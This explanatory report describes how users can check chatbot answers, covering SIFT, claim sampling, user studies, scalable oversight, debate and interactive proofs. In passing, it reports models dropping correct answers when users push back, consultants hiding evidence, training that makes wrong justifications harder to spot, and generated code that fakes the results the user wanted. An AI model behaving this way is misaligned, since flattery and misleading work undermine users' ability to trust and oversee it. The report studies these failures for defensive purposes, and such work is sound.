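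Lateral reading is part of SIFT, a four-step method that Caulfield developed: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace the claim to its origin. In *The SIFT method*, Willison (2025) thinks it looks useful for information that people gather with language models. Tracing is especially relevant there because Caulfield finds that chatbots often link to a page about a study instead of the study itself. In a class exercise on whether chocolate improves memory, participants followed a link to a news item and from there to the journal article. The article's highlights did not mention chocolate, but they did mention flavanols, a group of compounds found in cocoa. Tracing also shows when several pages that seem to agree have all copied the same original.

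### Asking for the evidence on both sides

Checking sources by hand takes time, so a user may first want the chatbot to collect the evidence. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield suggests entering the claim and then asking a neutral follow-up question about the evidence for and against it. Unlike "That's wrong", a neutral question doesn't tell the model which way to change its answer.

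Caulfield's example is a social media post claiming that Bowlero, an American chain of bowling centres, was ruining league bowling. Google's AI Mode, a search tool that writes answers with a language model, at first mostly restated the post. When asked for the evidence on both sides, it added the company's case, including the claim that one busy Saturday of casual play can earn about $60,000, while a league earns about $50,000 in 36 weeks. Many of the links led to Reddit, a discussion site, and Caulfield advises tracing the earnings claim before relying on it.

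*Is the LLM response wrong* (Willison, 2025) quotes several of these prompts from Caulfield. In one, the user asks for "facts and misconceptions and hype" about the claim, and in another, how the most recent information changes the analysis. In an example about a photograph said to show the wartime pilot Shirley Slade, AI Mode's answers sometimes treated the false caption as true. When the user asked for the evidence for and against the caption, the output was undecided at first but ended with the conclusion that the photograph was not of her.

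Caulfield reports that in more than a thousand tests, almost any neutral follow-up improved the answer on average, and questions about evidence helped most. "Are you sure?" did badly in a separate test, which Caulfield calls "very minimal" in *The End(s) of Argument*. The evidence is thin, though. Caulfield ran the larger set of tests while working with Google on teaching material, graded the replies with a homemade automatic scorer and has not shown the data. The method involves investigating a claim, listing what a good answer should contain and comparing the replies with that list. Caulfield says this is hard to do for open-ended questions, so the results apply mainly to checking specific claims.

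The benefit probably depends on web search, because a second question can make a tool with search look at more pages, while a model without it has only what it learned in training. Tran found that a retrieved sentence corrected errors mainly when it contained the answer, so new text doesn't always help. Asking for both sides can also make a settled question look open, so the user should consider the strength of the evidence as well as the number of points on each side. For an independent check, the user can enter the claim in a new chat without saying where it came from.

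### How many claims to check

A long report may contain a hundred claims, too many to look up. The claims that would change the user's decision always need checking. The user can check a random sample of the rest to get a sense of how reliable they are.

If a share q of the claims is false and the user checks n of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

If 10% of a report's claims are false, a user who checks five at random has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finding no errors, and might then conclude that the report is sound.

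| Share of claims that are false | 5 checks find none | 10 checks find none | 20 checks find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If 10% of the claims in an answer are false, a user would have to check 29 claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. This calculation assumes a long answer. In a short answer with 20 claims, two of them false, a user who checked five different claims would miss both false ones 55% of the time.

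A small sample is much better at showing that a report is unreliable than at showing that it is reliable. If 45% of a report's claims are false, five random checks will still find no errors one time in twenty. But a single failure among five is a strong reason to check more, or to stop relying on the report. The same is true of citations. At the average rates of unsupported claims that Onweller and colleagues measured, five random checks would find none of these claims about 2% of the time in a long GPT-5.4 report, and about 27% of the time in a Claude Opus 4.5 report.

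The sample has to be random because the claims that are easiest to look up, such as famous names and round dates, are also the ones a model is most likely to get right. The user can avoid this bias by numbering the claims and choosing among them with a random-number generator. The user must also be able to recognise a false claim when checking it. If 10% of the claims are false and the user notices only 60% of the false ones they look up, five checks will find no false claims 73% of the time. Sampling also can't reveal omissions, such as the missing kidney warning in the answer about the painkiller, because it covers only claims that are in the report.

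## What people do, and which errors they catch

Many people decide from an answer's appearance whether to check it, so they may not use any of the checks they know on a wrong answer that looks right. Some popular aids, such as asking for an explanation, make readers more confident but no better at spotting errors.

### When people check

In *The AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) looked for 11 habits in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In 12.3% of them, Claude produced a document, a program or something similar. Users gave more instructions in those conversations than in the others. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask for the model's reasons.

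People may ask fewer questions about work that looks finished. Anthropic offers two other explanations: accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen, and users may test the product elsewhere. The study covered only what users wrote in the chat, so someone who looked up a figure elsewhere would count as not having checked it. It also left out very short exchanges, and its users were probably more comfortable with AI than most people.

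Anthropic advises users to ask follow-up questions and push back on anything that doesn't feel right. It bases this advice on a correlation: users were 5.6 times as likely to question the model's reasoning in conversations where they built on its earlier replies. The figure doesn't show whether the answers improved.

Pushing back makes sense when the user knows something the model doesn't, such as who will read a letter. When the user can't judge a question of fact, an objection may express only doubt, and that can be enough to make a model abandon a right answer. A user who feels that something is off has good reason to test the answer outside the conversation. Anthropic also suggests setting terms at the start, such as asking Claude to point out wrong assumptions. Users set terms in only 30% of conversations. This advice fits the evidence better than pushing back does, since a standing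 instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues.

For *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026), Anthropic had an AI interviewer question 129 experienced users who had signed up for its courses. About half (51%) described checking Claude's work against something external, such as a source document, a test, a colleague or another AI. The most common obstacle, among the 62 who named one, was not knowing enough about the subject. Anthropic had expected it to be a lack of time. One learner watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice.

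Eighteen people described an error they had missed, and half of them said the error had changed how they worked. Some now make Claude quote its source before it recommends anything. These were volunteers describing their own habits, and most used AI every day, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary users.

*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in interviews with 36 graduate students. Thirty-one checked answers outside the model and 12 compared several models, often after an earlier failure had made them wary. One student had accepted a program for drawing a graph, then noticed that the graph stayed the same whatever the data. A function in the program simply produced the kind of result the student wanted to see. Rerunning the program with different data would have exposed this on the first day.

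In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% of chatbot users said they always verified answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. People probably check less than they reported, because some who claimed to check everything also admitted accepting summaries unchecked. Several respondents said they checked only when an answer seemed wrong or strange.

The habit of checking only answers that seem wrong limits how many errors even a good check can catch. The unaided readers in Denecke and Gabarron's experiment flagged 58% of the wrong medical answers. If they had followed up only the answers they flagged, using a check that catches 80% of errors, they would have caught 0.58 × 0.80, or 46%, of the errors. They would never have checked the 42% of wrong answers they didn't flag. It is safer to decide which answers to check by what would happen if they were wrong, as a quarter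 of the people in the survey said they did.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested which features of an answer help readers judge it. They gave 308 people eight two-option questions each, with prepared answers attributed to an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

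Participants who chose the other option in effect rejected Theta's answer, so the results give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each format.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But even with sources, people rejected wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones. They would probably do better on everyday topics, because the questions were unusually hard. Fewer than half of the people in a trial run got any given question right.

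Most of the benefit of sources seems to come from opening them, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When people had links but didn't open any, they rejected 24% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones, so they couldn't tell the two apart. When they opened at least one, they rejected 37% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones, and spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes compared with 1.1). Part of the difference may be due to participants choosing whether to click, since more careful readers may be more likely to open links. The links were also better than those many chatbots supply, because the researchers had confirmed that they were real and relevant.

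Contradictions in an explanation also helped participants reject wrong answers. For example, when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. This part of the evidence is weaker because the contradictions arose by chance, and in only three of the 12 wrong explanations. A later experiment, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), also found that people relied less on inconsistent answers, particularly after watching a video that presented language models as machines.

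Even so, most people accepted an answer they could have disproved with one division. A reader can check for this kind of error by comparing the first sentence of an answer with the numbers below it.

People may skip a check even when the source is in front of them and takes less than a minute to watch. In Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026), *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, 917 people answered questions about short videos. Some had an AI assistant that was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave false answers in the last. In that round, they answered without watching the relevant part of the video 45% of the time when the video was under a minute long, and 60% of the time when it was longer. Only about 20% of those answers were right. People who did watch the relevant part were just 5 to 9 percentage points less accurate than a group with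 no AI. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 throughout, so people who had been misled had little sense that anything was wrong.

People may have stopped watching for errors because two rounds had gone well. A user who tests a chatbot a few times and then stops checking could miss errors for the same reason, especially if the later questions are harder or the company has changed the model.

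### Whether seeing the working helps

One study found no sign that explanations help people check answers, even in mathematics, where a reader can follow the steps. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether answers to competition problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. Each student judged eight answers with a justification and eight without, so the difference is four judgements out of 152 and could easily be chance.

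These students had passed a mathematics test and could often work out the answer themselves. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a measure of how well justifications help people to tell right answers from wrong ones, which they call verifiability. Raters first judge each answer without its justification. This sorts the answers into four groups: right answers that the raters accepted or rejected, and wrong answers that they accepted or rejected. The raters then judge the answers with the justifications, and verifiability is their average accuracy across the four groups:

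v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on both groups of right answers and 0% on both groups of wrong ones, so v is 0.5. It is still 0.5 if the model is right 90% of the time, even though accepting everything would then give 90% accuracy. A reader who scored 95% and 60% on the right answers, and 80% and 45% on the wrong ones, would have a v of 0.70.

Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability, mainly because raters had more trouble recognising their wrong answers. Preference training can also make wrong answers harder to recognise. After one small model was trained this way, raters' accuracy on school mathematics fell from 72% to 60% for wrong answers that had already fooled them once. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes faulty justifications more fluent and removes clues to the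 error.

The raters in these comparisons were three small commercial language models. Their verdicts agreed only moderately with the students', so the pattern may be weaker for people. The few questions that a strong model gets wrong may also be harder to judge, and sorting the answers into groups probably only partly corrects for that.

Rewriting a justification in simpler language, or making it sound less certain, did not reliably help the raters. A user who asks a chatbot to explain its answer more simply may therefore understand it better but be no more likely to notice that it is wrong. In mathematics, comparing the answer with several others and pointing out where they disagreed did help. On factual questions, the reliable improvement came from having a stronger model check each claim.

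### Several answers side by side

An app could show several answers at once so that users don't have to open new chats. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, gave 252 people one or more passages that a model had written in answer to the same question. When the passages conflicted, people thought the AI was less capable but understood the information better. The improvement was clearest with two passages rather than three.

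*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) compared showing participants one GPT-4 answer with showing them ten. Seeing ten made no significant difference to how much participants trusted the model, how human it seemed or how much effort the task took. With only 19 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

In the interviews, one participant said that if the main answer never changed, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another concluded from ten matching answers that the model must be using a reliable source. Matching answers don't justify that much trust, because a model can repeat a learned error every time.

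One of the questions was a logic puzzle. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, Olive has a sister, Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Who has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but in one set of ten answers, eight began by naming Keira, and two of those eight then contradicted themselves by naming Clarissa. A reader who went with the most common opening answer would have chosen the wrong person, while one who compared the reasoning had a good chance of finding the mistake.

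Disagreement between answers did not always make people cautious. One participant took the variety as a sign that the model was knowledgeable, and another thought it made the model more human.

### Answering before the AI does

People are less likely to adopt a wrong answer if they have already thought about the question. Designers use the term "cognitive forcing" for measures that make people think first. *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) is the best-known experiment, with 199 participants. In different versions, people had to make a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, ask for the suggestion, or wait for it. These measures reduced overreliance more than explanations did.

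These designs also made the system less pleasant to use. Participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced overreliance most, so companies have little reason to adopt them. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others. The extra time depends on the question, because the user has to attempt an answer or wait before getting any help.

The method doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. Zhu and colleagues also point out that these measures can reduce reliance on wrong answers without making people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. A person who has committed to a bad guess may reject a good answer from the AI.

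A guess from someone who knows nothing about the subject is nearly useless for checking an answer. If a tenant guesses "one month" and the chatbot answers "two months", the tenant learns almost nothing about the law from the mismatch. Users do better to take a minute to write down what they do know, such as facts the answer must take into account or the limits a loan payment must fall between, and compare the answer with that.

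### When non-experts question a model

Researchers studying scalable oversight look for ways for people or weaker systems to supervise AI that knows more than they do. In an encouraging early experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could talk to a fairly unreliable model answered hard questions better than the model alone or people without it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those results and found that people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right on factual questions. The longer conversations did not necessarily cause the errors, because those questions may have been harder. Much of the gain may simply have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. That strategy would work less well on questions where the person knows nothing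 that the model doesn't.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 192 people answered two-option questions of that kind about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a guess and then questioned GPT-3.5, which they knew to be right most of the time but not always. The instructions recommended sensible techniques, such as asking for specific facts first and testing each option in a separate conversation.

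Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. A typical participant spent about seven minutes on each question. The model alone had scored 75%, so participants would have done better to accept its original answer every time. They gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong (38%), but the wrong answer to about 103 of the 576 that it had got right (18%). They lost more right answers than they gained because the model had been right three times as often as it had been wrong.

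In 20 of the 72 successful cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both, so they were in effect using consistency probes. The model was already old at the time, and a current one might contradict itself less often when it is wrong.

Half of the participants also read an argument for each option before the conversation. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but that difference could be due to chance. The arguments did help on questions the model got wrong, but people who read them were worse at estimating how likely they were to be right. So asking for the best argument for each option may be most useful when the user already has a reason to doubt the answer.

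In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online, some with guidance from the same model. The guidance did not help overall, and both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This is consistent with confirmation bias, in which people who have already seen an answer give more weight to evidence that fits it.

People who sense a problem may still accept the answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people worked with a chatbot researchers had primed with false information. Those who relied on it most sometimes hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but still adopted the false information. Those who relied on it least tended to read the task carefully first and work more independently after checking the reply. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues saw something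 similar when 16 people repeated a set of tasks with suggested prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". People kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, though their confidence rose in 19.

### Judging a debate between two models

The strongest evidence that argument can help a non-expert comes from debates, in which two debaters defend opposing answers and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer and the judge can ask questions.

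In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), the debaters had read a long story and the judges had not. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

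Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the consultant in these comparisons had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In the human consultancies, judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent has the knowledge and the motive to bring that evidence out. Recchia and colleagues report that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. The chatbot in the puzzle experiment by Jones and colleagues was a consultant in this sense.

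A user who contradicts a chatbot usually does not know whether the objection is right, and the model may agree simply because the user objected. In a debate, an informed opponent makes the objection, and both debaters keep their positions whatever the judge seems to think. The judges in these two experiments could also see which quotations really came from the story, so they did not have to trust either debater for that part of the evidence.

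These results don't carry over directly to everyday questions. In the experiments, one of the two answers was always correct. If the notice period is three months, a user who sets up a debate between "one month" and "two months" won't learn that. Debate may also help less when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak models as judges and found that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but it beat letting the judge answer alone mainly when the debaters had a text the judge could not see.

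A user can set up a rough debate by asking two new sessions to defend opposing answers and quote a source for each main point, without revealing which answer the user prefers. The user then has to open the sources, because two fluent arguments without evidence don't help a non-expert decide which answer is right.

### When questioning amounts to proof

Computer scientists have long studied interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier tests claims by a much more powerful prover. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc adapt the idea to a person questioning a language model. The person asks the model for a detail of their choice, then checks it. They accept the claim once it has passed enough checks to reach a threshold set in advance, and reject it if any check fails or time runs out first.

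The method comes with a guarantee if several conditions hold:

- The claim is definitely true or false and stays the same throughout.
- Each check has a known limit on how often a false claim can pass it, whatever the model replies.
- There is also a known limit on how often the person carries out a check wrongly.

A model's reply to "Are you sure?" doesn't count as evidence that its answer is correct, because nobody knows how often a model would repeat a false claim when asked this. Asking for clarification doesn't provide evidence either, but it may help the user choose the next check.

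Freivalds' test for multiplying tables of numbers does meet the second condition, because a wrong product passes a round at most half the time. Suppose a person makes a mistake in 2% of rounds. In the worst case, every such mistake turns a failure into a pass, so a false claim passes a round with probability at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.51. Suppose also that the model supplies what the person needs in 99% of rounds. A true claim then passes a round with probability at least 0.99 × 0.98, or 0.97. If these limits hold in every round, the results after several rounds are:

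| Rounds required | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 97% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 55% |

More rounds of checking protect against false claims, but they also give people more chances to reject a true one by mistake. People make more mistakes when they are tired, so a long review can be worse than a short one. A small check that someone can do reliably may also be more useful than a large one that demands more attention than they have.

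However, the checks must have a good chance of catching an error. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc give the example of an organiser who looks for conflicts in a conference schedule by picking one speaker or room requirement at random and comparing it with fixed records. If the schedule breaks only one of its 100 requirements, each random check has a 1/100 chance of finding the problem, and twenty checks would miss it 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Reducing that to 5% would take about 300 random checks with repeats allowed, so checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker.

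Most everyday questions don't have such limits. Nobody knows how often asking for details would expose a false claim about tenancy law, since the model might invent the details too. The approach is most useful when the user has reliable records, as the organiser does, or software that can check each step.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc have not tested the method on people. In their simulations, a second language model acted as the verifier on very hard science and general-knowledge questions. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. Splitting a review into small parts can also fail when the checks require judgement. In earlier experiments that Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite, each person saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied so much that the combined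 verdict was unreliable.
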